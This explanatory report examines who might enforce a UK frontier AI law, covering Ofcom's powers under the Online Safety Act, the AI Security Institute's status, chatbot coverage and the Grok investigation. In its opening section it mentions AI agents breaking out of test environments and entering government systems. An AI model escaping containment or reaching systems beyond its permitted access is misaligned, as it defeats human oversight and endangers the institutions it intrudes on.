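# Ofcom, the AI Security Institute and the question of who would enforce a UK frontier AI law

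## The two bodies and the frontier AI law that Britain does not have

Ofcom (the Office of Communications) is the United Kingdom's regulator for broadcasting, telecoms, post and, since 2023, online safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research body that tests advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that build them. Neither is responsible for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any time, because the UK has no law placing duties on their developers. Labour promised one in 2024. The questions of whether Parliament should pass it and who would enforce it became pressing in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Roughly speaking, Ofcom has the legal powers and AISI has the knowledge of the models, and much of the dispute is about how hard it would be to combine the two.

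### A regulator and a research directorate

Parliament created Ofcom through the Office of Communications Act 2002. At the end of 2003 it took over from five older regulators, whose separate remits made less sense once television, telephone and internet services began to run over the same networks. Parliament has since added to Ofcom's duties several times, including postal services in 2011 and online safety in October 2023. The Online Safety Act requires certain internet services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. The responsible secretary of state appoints Ofcom's chair and the other non-executive members of its board, and they appoint the chief executive. Most of Ofcom's money comes from fees on the industries it regulates and from a share of what it collects for radio spectrum licences. Ofcom reports to Parliament every year, and select committees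 question its leaders. Ministers can set strategic priorities for it, but they do not ordinarily decide its cases.

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, a few days after the Online Safety Act became law. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains why it was created. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge about weapons and national security that only governments hold. The department gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis.

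In the same paper, the department wrote that the new institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The department expected it to provide early warning and help other people make better-informed decisions.

No Act sets out who chooses the AI Security Institute's leaders. They hold government appointments, and the posts have changed hands quickly. In mid-2026 the institute listed an interim director, Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. The Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's move from chief technology officer to vice-chair in a press release, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*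 (2026). Taxpayers fund the institute through whichever department it belongs to, at £66 million a year by its own mid-2026 figure. It answers to that department's ministers and, through them, to Parliament.

Ofcom is a regulator, with powers over people outside government that an Act gives it. It can require a company to hand over information, decide that the company has broken a duty, and impose a penalty that the courts will uphold. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it has no separate legal existence and no authority over a company beyond what the department's ministers have. It can ask a developer for a model, but the developer can refuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI's access to models as dependent on the companies' goodwill.

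A recurring proposal is to put AISI on a "statutory footing", which means that an Act would set out its existence and functions. That would make AISI harder to abolish or redirect, because a minister would have to go back to Parliament. It need not give AISI any enforcement powers, although the phrase can suggest otherwise. The Climate Change Committee, for example, which the Climate Change Act 2008 created, advises the government and reports to Parliament on progress towards emissions targets, but it cannot fine anyone.

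A government can also enforce a law without a separate statutory body. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block company takeovers on security grounds, and the Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants with no statutory existence of its own, does the casework. So a frontier AI law could in principle leave AISI as it is and give enforcement powers to a minister whom it advises, or it could make AISI permanent without giving it those powers.

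It also matters which powers a law would grant. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the Commons select committee that shadows the business department, published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. One is the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models, and another is the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. A law could fill the first gap and leave the second open. AISI would be a much stronger tester if it had a legal right to test every new model, but it would hardly be a regulator in the ordinary sense if it had no say over their release.

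### The promised law

The Sunak government set out its policy on regulating AI in a 2023 white paper, before it founded AISI later that year. Existing regulators would oversee AI wherever people used it, so the medicines regulator would cover AI in medical devices and the financial regulator would cover AI in banking. No single body would govern the models themselves. AISI was to supply evidence for this system of regulation.

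In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech later that month, in which a government sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim of placing requirements on those developers but did not include a bill. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, noted that neither the speech nor its briefing notes specified the requirements. The firm could tell only that Labour planned something far narrower than the European Union's AI Act, which covers many kinds of AI system and the businesses that use them.

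The government came closest to a plan in its reply to a Commons committee that had studied the governance of AI. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* summarises the reply. The note is undated, but it uses the institute's original name, which suggests it was written before the spring of 2025. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would consult shortly on a law for the small number of organisations developing the most powerful models, and would put the institute on a statutory footing "to strengthen its role". Sector regulators would continue to handle particular uses of AI.

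That plan would have kept the existing policy and added a frontier AI law on top. On Radmore's account, it left open who would enforce that law. AISI was promised a footing, but the summary contains nothing about a power to compel or punish developers.

Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change to Parliament in *AI Security Institute*. He said the institute's work concerned serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

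Kyle's claim that the new name better described what the staff had always done was only partly right. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had named societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four early priorities for testing, and Kyle was now assigning bias to other programmes. He kept the concern that models might become dangerous without a malicious user. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not mention a statutory footing for the institute in either document. Because it had none, a minister could change its name and narrow its remit by announcement.

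A parliamentarian asked whether the secretary of state planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister who replied on 18 July 2025, wrote in *AI Security Institute* that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that the existing expert regulators were best placed to do it. Her answer covered only the lower layer of the earlier plan and did not mention the institute or the developers of frontier models. Strictly, it ruled nothing out, because "most" allows exceptions and the 2024 promise had concerned only a handful of companies.

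Starmer's government again left an AI bill out of the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. The privacy professionals' association IAPP covered the speech under the headline *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Lewis Silkin, found AI only as a minor part of other proposals, chiefly a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let businesses try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. A provision of that kind puts no duty on the developer of a frontier model. This appears still to be the latest King's Speech, since each one opens a new session of Parliament and the Commons committee's report of 18 November 2026 belongs to the 2026–27 session.

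### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI since its founding. The result for Ofcom is reasonably clear. Ball (2026) reported on 29 July, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, that the culture department, which had shared oversight of Ofcom with DSIT, would now oversee it alone and be renamed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The official fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not name Ofcom but gives DCMS responsibility for telecoms, media and online safety, the main parts of Ofcom's work.

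AISI's new home is harder to pin down, because the official descriptions differ:

- On 21 July the government told Parliament that responsibility for AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government. According to Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, the changes were to take practical effect that day where possible. The fact sheet of 22 July has the same destination.
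- On 24 July a press release, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, had AISI moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.
- In October the home page of the AI Security Institute still described it as a directorate of DSIT, and so did the foot of the page on which its directors published their letter to Burnham on 30 November.

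The last of these is probably out of date, since the department it names had lost its functions months before. The first two are compatible if the new office counts as part of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office has since acted as the parent department, announcing Leung's appointment in September and issuing joint statements with AISI in October. AISI now seems to belong to the centre of government and to work close to the prime minister.

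As a result, the two bodies now answer to different ministers. Until July, a single department housed AISI and shared in overseeing Ofcom. Ball reported that frontier and emerging technologies would go to a third department, the business department under Jonathan Reynolds. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet without being a full member, and Ball doubted how much of this work Narayan would oversee from day to day. One of these ministers would need to take responsibility for a frontier AI law.

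### The position in December 2026

Ministers spoke more urgently about AI that autumn but did not introduce a frontier AI bill. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from attack. Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anything would happen when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

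Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists measures including a Cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Burnham hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of the compact's four proposed guardrails would allow independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks. At home, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The cyber security bill was the only bill among the measures.

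Reynolds took a firmer line against a domestic law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that the business secretary rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. The fear was that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Constantin, citing the *Guardian*, reports that officials have a narrower worry that AISI could lose the early access to American models on which its testing depends if Britain creates a new regulator.

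## Which AI chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom already regulates many of the services through which people use frontier models, under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament designed mainly for social media and search engines. The Act has no category for chatbots, so it covers a chatbot only if the service fits one of its other definitions. That depends on the service's features, such as whether users can share the chatbot's output with each other, and not on the capability of the underlying model.

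### Three routes into the Act

Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* on 8 November 2024 in response to two incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Ofcom had also just learned that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two other teenagers murdered in 2023. In the letter, Ofcom reminded companies what the Act already covered, without making new rules, and described three ways a generative AI service could fall under the Act.

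One way a chatbot can be covered is by being a user-to-user service, or part of one. The Online Safety Act 2023 defines this as an internet service on which content that one user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". The word "may" means that the service only has to make such an encounter possible. Ofcom gave the example of a group chat in which several people talk to the same chatbot. The chatbot can be the main feature of the service or a small part of a social media platform.

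A chatbot can also be a search service if it lets people search more than one website or database. Ofcom says this includes tools that modify or add to the results of an existing search engine, and standalone tools that fetch live results from the internet.

The last way a site or app can fall under the Act is by including a generative AI tool that can produce pornographic material, but the duties are much lighter. Providers of user-to-user and search services have to assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, take proportionate measures to reduce it, and make it easy to report. A provider covered only because of pornography has to use highly effective age checks to keep children out, and has no general duty to deal with illegal content. Ofcom has used this part of the Act against a chatbot company, Novi Ltd. The Society for Computers and Law reported, in *Ofcom investigates AI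 companion chatbot service*, that the regulator was examining the age checks of Novi, whose AI companions had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025.

Ofcom said in a note to the letter that these duties apply to pornography in image, video or audio form. A companion chatbot that only writes sexual messages therefore seems to fall outside them.

### Four chatbots

A social network with a built-in chatbot is a user-to-user service, so its provider already has duties under the Act. If a user posts an image that the chatbot made, the Act treats the post like any other, regardless of where the user made the image. On this basis, Ofcom could investigate the social network X over its built-in chatbot, Grok.

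The Act can cover a service but leave out many of the private conversations that users have with its chatbot. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, that the provider of a user-to-user service has to act only on user-generated content. The output of an account that the provider controls is not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot runs the account. The provider may have to consider the chatbot in its risk assessment, but whether it has to act on a harmful private answer is doubtful.

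By contrast, when a user designs a chatbot character and publishes it on a site for others to talk to, Ofcom regards everything the character writes as user-generated content, even though the conversation is private and a model composes each reply. On this reading, the Act covers the clones of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Rather oddly, it would not cover the same characters by this route if the company had written them itself and each user could only talk to them alone, because no user would then encounter anything another user had made.

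An assistant that searches the live web is a search service. Ofcom's example was a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. Many assistants search for some questions and answer others from the model alone, and Ofcom did not address that mixture in the letter. The Act's duties on search services concern "search content", roughly what people encounter in or through search results, which fits a page of links better than an answer that involved no search. This may be partly why Ofcom has avoided a general ruling on ChatGPT. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Ofcom had admitted such chatbots occupy a grey area. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach as "case by case".

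A standalone chatbot answers only from its own model and gives users no way to share anything with each other, so it is not covered by either of the main routes into the Act. Ofcom said in its public guidance of 18 December 2025, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. If a user copies an answer from a standalone chatbot and posts it on a social network, the Act applies to the post, and the social network has to deal with it.

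Ofcom had been slow to say which chatbots the Act left out. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called its response "muddled and confused". According to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025), Burrows complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties. That was a little unfair, because the letter had answered the question for several kinds of service. But it gave no example of a chatbot outside the Act, and campaigners needed to know what the Act left out to ask Parliament for a change.

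The test is an awkward way to regulate frontier AI. A provider can bring its chatbot under the Act by adding web search and take it out again by removing the feature. Two companies can offer the same frontier model to the public, yet only one may have duties under the Act. Licensing a model to other businesses does not by itself count as running a user-to-user or search service. The developers of the best-known models have duties under the Act because they also run popular consumer services.

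### Section 216A

In its December guidance, Ofcom wrote that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Two months later Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised a change. A UK government press release of 16 February 2026 described a plan to "shut a legal loophole" and force all chatbot providers to comply with the Act's illegal content duties. On 2 March ministers tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then in the House of Lords. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explained that work with Ofcom had led the government to identify an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI.

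The gap is probably small by number of users. In July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. The department gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because popular assistants tend to have web search. User numbers are not a good measure of harm, though, because a little-known companion app can do a great deal of damage to the few people who rely on it.

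Ministers asked Parliament for a power to extend the Act instead of writing the new duties into the bill. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government argued that chatbots need their own duties because they work differently from search engines and social media, and that it would not know which duties were effective until it had consulted and gathered evidence. A power would let it act on the results without waiting for another suitable bill. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, agreed that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, but thought these would further complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive.

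The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April. Section 248 inserted a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. Since that day, the secretary of state has had the power to amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, for two purposes. The first concerns the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, such as an image of child abuse generated by a chatbot. The second concerns the risk of harm to them from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are the crimes, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, against which the Online Safety Act requires particular steps. The purposes overlap, but a chatbot that helps a fraudster to plan a scam facilitates a priority offence even if nothing it writes is illegal in itself.

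The regulations can apply to any "AI service", meaning any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, however little of its content comes from AI. On its face, this includes chatbots, image generators and online word processors with a writing assistant. Ministers can narrow the scope by exempting particular kinds of service or setting thresholds that a service has to meet before duties apply. They can also make different rules for different tools.

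The regulations may impose these duties on providers, or similar ones:

- The illegal content duties that user-to-user and search services already have. These include assessing risks, taking measures against illegal content, running reporting and complaints systems, and keeping records. Some of the existing duties cover only priority illegal content, and ministers may extend the equivalent duties for AI services to illegal AI-generated content of every kind.
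- The duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content, which existing services owe to the National Crime Agency.
- The duties to tackle fraudulent advertising, which at present apply only to certain categories of large service. For AI services, they could cover fraudulent advertisements whether or not AI had generated them.

Ministers may also extend Ofcom's powers to cover AI services. They may let it charge these services fees, demand information from them, and enforce the new duties, including with fines. They may also have it assess the services' risks in its register of risks, and let it issue notices about AI-generated terrorism and child abuse content and write codes of practice and guidance. Ofcom already has most of these functions for other services, and the government presented this continuity as a way to give companies regulatory certainty.

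The regulations can cover services based abroad, even those with no UK office, if they have links with the UK. The regulations must use equivalents of the Act's existing tests for such links. Under those tests, a service has UK links if it has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. A smaller service also qualifies if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

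Ministers may not use the power in section 216A to change the Act's definition of harm, which is physical or psychological harm. The power's purposes also do not cover content that is legal but harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder, although user-to-user and search services must protect children from it. Even if ministers used the power fully, a standalone chatbot would probably still have fewer duties towards children than a social network has. It is debatable how far the power's two purposes would cover the risks of frontier models.

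Ministers can make regulations under section 216A only after the Commons and the Lords have each approved a draft. Members can debate the draft but ordinarily cannot amend it. The government chose this "draft affirmative" procedure partly because section 216A contains a "Henry VIII" power, which lets ministers change an Act without passing another. The government also said it would consult before making regulations, but section 216A does not require it to.

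On 14 April, Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told MPs that the change meant general-purpose chatbots "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images or face enforcement from Ofcom (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). This made the change sound stronger than it was, because section 216A places no duty on anyone until ministers make regulations. In July the government again promised to act "swiftly" on the loophole, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of draft regulations or of a consultation devoted to them. On 16 November, when Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, told Parliament about changes to Ofcom's codes of practice, he still described the Act as placing duties on user-to-user and search services (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026).

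Section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires the secretary of state to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards the regulations, unless a draft is before Parliament by then. A report of little progress would satisfy this duty. For now, standalone chatbots are outside the Online Safety Act unless they can generate pornography.

### The criminal offence that Parliament dropped

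The Crime and Policing Act does not also make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot, though lawyers have given conflicting accounts of this. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* mistakenly lists an offence of creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content among the Act's contents. The mistake is understandable because the offence was in the bill for about a month.

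The Lords added the chatbot offence on 18 March, against the government's wishes. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, led the proposal. Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, reported that companies would have had to assess and reduce risks, with up to five years' imprisonment for breaches. According to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety for adult users. For under-18s, it extended to content harmful to children, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot to the public in the UK.

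The Commons rejected the amendments, and on 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that 115 peers voted with her and 121 against. In place of the offence, the government offered the progress report that section 249 now requires. Kidron dismissed this in the debate as "process not action". Lord Hanson replied for the government that the two sides shared an aim but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to reach it. RPC's note of 11 June still treated the offence as pending, about six weeks after the bill had become law without it.

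Kidron also objected that the promised regulations would not extend to enforcement or redress. The objection about enforcement seems inconsistent with section 216A, which lets ministers give Ofcom the same enforcement powers over AI services as it has over other services. The objection about redress is stronger, because Ofcom does not settle individual complaints and a parent whose child is in crisis would still have no body to turn to.

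The Act does contain narrower offences about AI tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* identifies new crimes concerning AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, which apply to companies as well as individuals. Separately, Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Kidron's offence would have gone much further, because it applied to the developers and suppliers of general-purpose chatbots and required work before release. In that respect it was closer to a frontier AI law than anything in the Online Safety Act, although it concerned harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities in general.

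### Children's access to chatbots

A second Act of April 2026 may change more for chatbots than section 216A does, at least in the short run. Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. It lets the secretary of state make regulations requiring providers to block or restrict access by children below a chosen age to specified internet services or particular features of them. The regulations can name any internet service, including a chatbot that fits none of the three routes, and the harm does not have to come from illegal content. Ministers can give Ofcom the power to enforce the requirements, and Ofcom must provide research and advice for the regulations when ministers ask for it.

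Ministers have less freedom to leave this power unused. The Act requires them to make whatever provision they consider appropriate following *Growing up in the online world*, a consultation that ran from March to May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, the first regulations are due within 12 months of a progress statement, which the government published on 15 June. If ministers miss that deadline, they must explain why to Parliament and then have six more months.

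The government has announced that it will bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content and stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play features. These measures should cover the text-only companions that the pornography route appears to miss. Chatbots will also have to impose regular breaks on users under 18, because respondents to the consultation worried about emotional dependency. The government has not decided how long or frequent the breaks should be. It is considering action against chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and has not ruled out barring children from some of them. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt.

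The government plans to regulate social media before chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), which the department updated in September after taking over online safety, promises a first set of regulations before the end of 2026. These will ban under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027. In the July response, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, promised further regulations within a year, which would put the chatbot rules in the first half of 2027 or a little later. Ministers have yet to define which chatbots those rules will cover.

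## What Ofcom can demand, order and fine

Once an AI service falls under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can make its provider answer questions and run tests, order it to change the service, and fine it up to a tenth of its revenue. Ofcom has used only some of these powers on AI products. Its main AI case, about sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made on the social network X, was still open in early December 2026, almost eleven months after it began.

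### Gathering evidence

Ofcom's basic tool is the information notice, a legally binding demand for information. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require any information it needs to carry out its online safety functions or to decide whether to use them. It does not have to suspect a breach, because the purposes listed in the section include research and writing codes of practice. Ofcom can require a company to generate information it does not already hold. It can also require a provider to let an authorised person watch remotely while its algorithms and other systems run, or while it performs a test Ofcom has asked for. Ofcom must give the provider at least seven days' notice of a live viewing.

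Parliament had social media in mind, but the wording suits AI services quite well. Ofcom could probably require the provider of a regulated chatbot to test it with a set of prompts and report how often it produced illegal content.

Ofcom can also send a notice to anyone who appears to have the information it needs, or to be able to generate it. If a social network uses a chatbot that another company developed, Ofcom can send the developer a notice too. It cannot insist on watching the developer's tests live, because that power covers only providers of regulated services and certain businesses that support them, such as payment companies.

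Ofcom must state in the notice what it wants and why, and the demand must be proportionate to how it will use the answers. A company can withhold legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. It can also challenge the notice in the High Court, as Meta, TikTok and X did in 2026.

That case began in February, when Ofcom demanded detailed figures on content moderation from the three companies. The figures included how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Stanciuc's *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (2026) reported that X called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October. Hudson's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data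 to Ofcom* (2026) described the case as the first legal test of the power. The companies lost because they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

An AI company that objected to the cost of answering would probably have to meet the same standard. The ruling is less useful for predicting what would happen if Ofcom demanded tests of a model, because the three companies were challenging a request for statistics.

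Ofcom can also require a report on a company from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". Under section 104, Ofcom either appoints the expert or makes the company appoint one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in both cases. Its current and former staff, its relevant suppliers and other internet companies must give the expert any help the expert reasonably requires. Ofcom needs stronger grounds for this than for an information notice. It must consider the report necessary to assess a possible breach, or to understand the risk of a future breach at a company that may commit one. This may be the most useful of the powers for AI, because Ofcom could use it to have people who know how to test models report on the developer of a regulated chatbot at the developer's expense.

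Ofcom seems to have made little use of live viewings or experts' reports, although both powers came into force in January 2024. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* notes that Ofcom had indicated it would keep them for the most serious cases. In May 2026, Ofcom said it was "exploring" their use to check companies' answers to its information requests.

Once Ofcom opens an investigation, section 105 requires the provider to cooperate fully. Section 106 lets Ofcom summon the provider's current and former officers and employees for interview. Interviewees can withhold privileged material, and section 120 limits the use of their answers against them in criminal trials. Schedule 12 adds powers to audit the provider and to enter and inspect premises, with or without a warrant, but these powers are of little use when the engineers and servers are in California.

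Several ways of obstructing Ofcom are crimes, which a criminal court would have to try:

| Failure | Section | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with an information notice | 109(1) | Fine |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information in reply to a notice | 109(3) | Two years in prison |
| Encrypting, altering or destroying information to keep it from Ofcom | 109(4) and (5) | Two years in prison |
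| Failing to comply with an audit notice without a reasonable excuse | 111(1) | Fine |
| Refusing an interview without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly giving false answers in one | 112(2) and (3) | Fine |

A company that misses the deadline for answering a notice has a defence if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. The offences in section 109 apply only to providers of regulated services, so a model developer that does not provide one would not commit a crime under that section by refusing to answer, though Ofcom could still fine it.

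Ofcom can also require the provider to name a senior manager who can ensure compliance with the notice. If the company then commits an offence under section 109, the manager commits one too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament was in this respect harsher on companies that mislead the regulator than on those that fail to protect their users, since doing too little about illegal content breaches a regulatory duty but is not in itself a crime under the Act.

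### Decisions, fines and court orders

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention under section 130 of the Online Safety Act 2023. The notice must identify the duty and give Ofcom's reasons. If it proposes a fine, it must also state and justify the amount. The company then has a set period to reply with evidence, and can dispute the facts, Ofcom's reading of the law, the proposed remedy or the size of the fine. Ofcom may then drop the case or, if it is satisfied that the company broke the duty, issue a final "confirmation decision" under section 132. The company can appeal that decision to the Upper Tribunal under section 168.

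A confirmation decision can order the company to take particular steps, but only in the design or operation of the service in the UK or as it affects UK users. For example, Ofcom could order a social network to disable an image generator for UK users, but the company could leave it running elsewhere.

Two of the detailed rules matter for AI. Section 134 applies when a company's risk assessment was inadequate and Ofcom has found a risk of serious harm that the company is not controlling. Ofcom can then treat the assessment as if it had identified that risk, and the company has to deal with it. Ofcom could use this rule against a provider that had added an AI feature without considering how people might abuse it. Section 136 lets Ofcom order a company to use software that detects illegal content, but outside pornography cases the software may analyse users' content only if they communicated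 it publicly. Ofcom probably could not use this power to make a company scan private conversations with chatbot characters, even where Ofcom regards the characters' replies as user-generated content.

If the company does not take the steps Ofcom ordered, Ofcom can ask a civil court for an injunction. Section 138 also makes it a crime to disobey certain requirements, including those that Ofcom has designated as concerning child sexual exploitation and abuse.

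The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies to any company with qualifying revenue above £180 million. Under section 137, Ofcom can impose a single sum, a daily penalty for as long as the company fails to comply with an order, or both.

Meta is challenging Ofcom's use of global revenue to set both the maximum fines and the fees that companies pay towards the cost of regulation, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*. If Meta wins, Ofcom will have to recalculate both for other large platforms as well. The High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026) records that a judge allowed the case to proceed in March 2026. The court had not ruled by the end of October, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026), a Ukrainian summary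 of reporting by Reuters. The ruling would matter a good deal to an American AI developer with most of its customers outside Britain.

Ofcom needs a court order to cut a service off. A court can order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from the service under section 144, or internet providers to block access to it under section 146, and can make interim orders while a case continues. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes these orders as a remedy for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and says a court may impose them only where they are appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to apply for blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. It would presumably be even more reluctant to seek one against an assistant that millions of people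 use for ordinary work.

### The Grok investigation

Around the start of 2026, people were using the Grok account on X to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Users could ask the account to undress someone in a photograph, and the resulting image could spread on X like any other post. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, according to Ofcom, X said it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

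Ofcom investigated whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had done enough to reduce them. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) noted that this included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. This requirement is the closest the Online Safety Act comes to a safety check before release, but the company carries out the assessment itself and does not need Ofcom's approval to go ahead.

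The investigation covered X and the Grok account on it. People could also use Grok through a standalone service from its developer, xAI. On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by that service because of the Act's scope test. Ofcom could therefore investigate an image of a real woman in her underwear that Grok made on X, but perhaps not one made in xAI's own app.

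Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a case about whether xAI used proper age checks for pornographic material. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks the X investigation, lists no such case. Even a successful case would have addressed children's access to the images, not the victims' complaint.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into both companies on 3 February. It planned to examine Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether the companies had built in safeguards against the use of personal data to make harmful images. Its investigation therefore extended further into the model's development than Ofcom's did, but only on questions of personal data.

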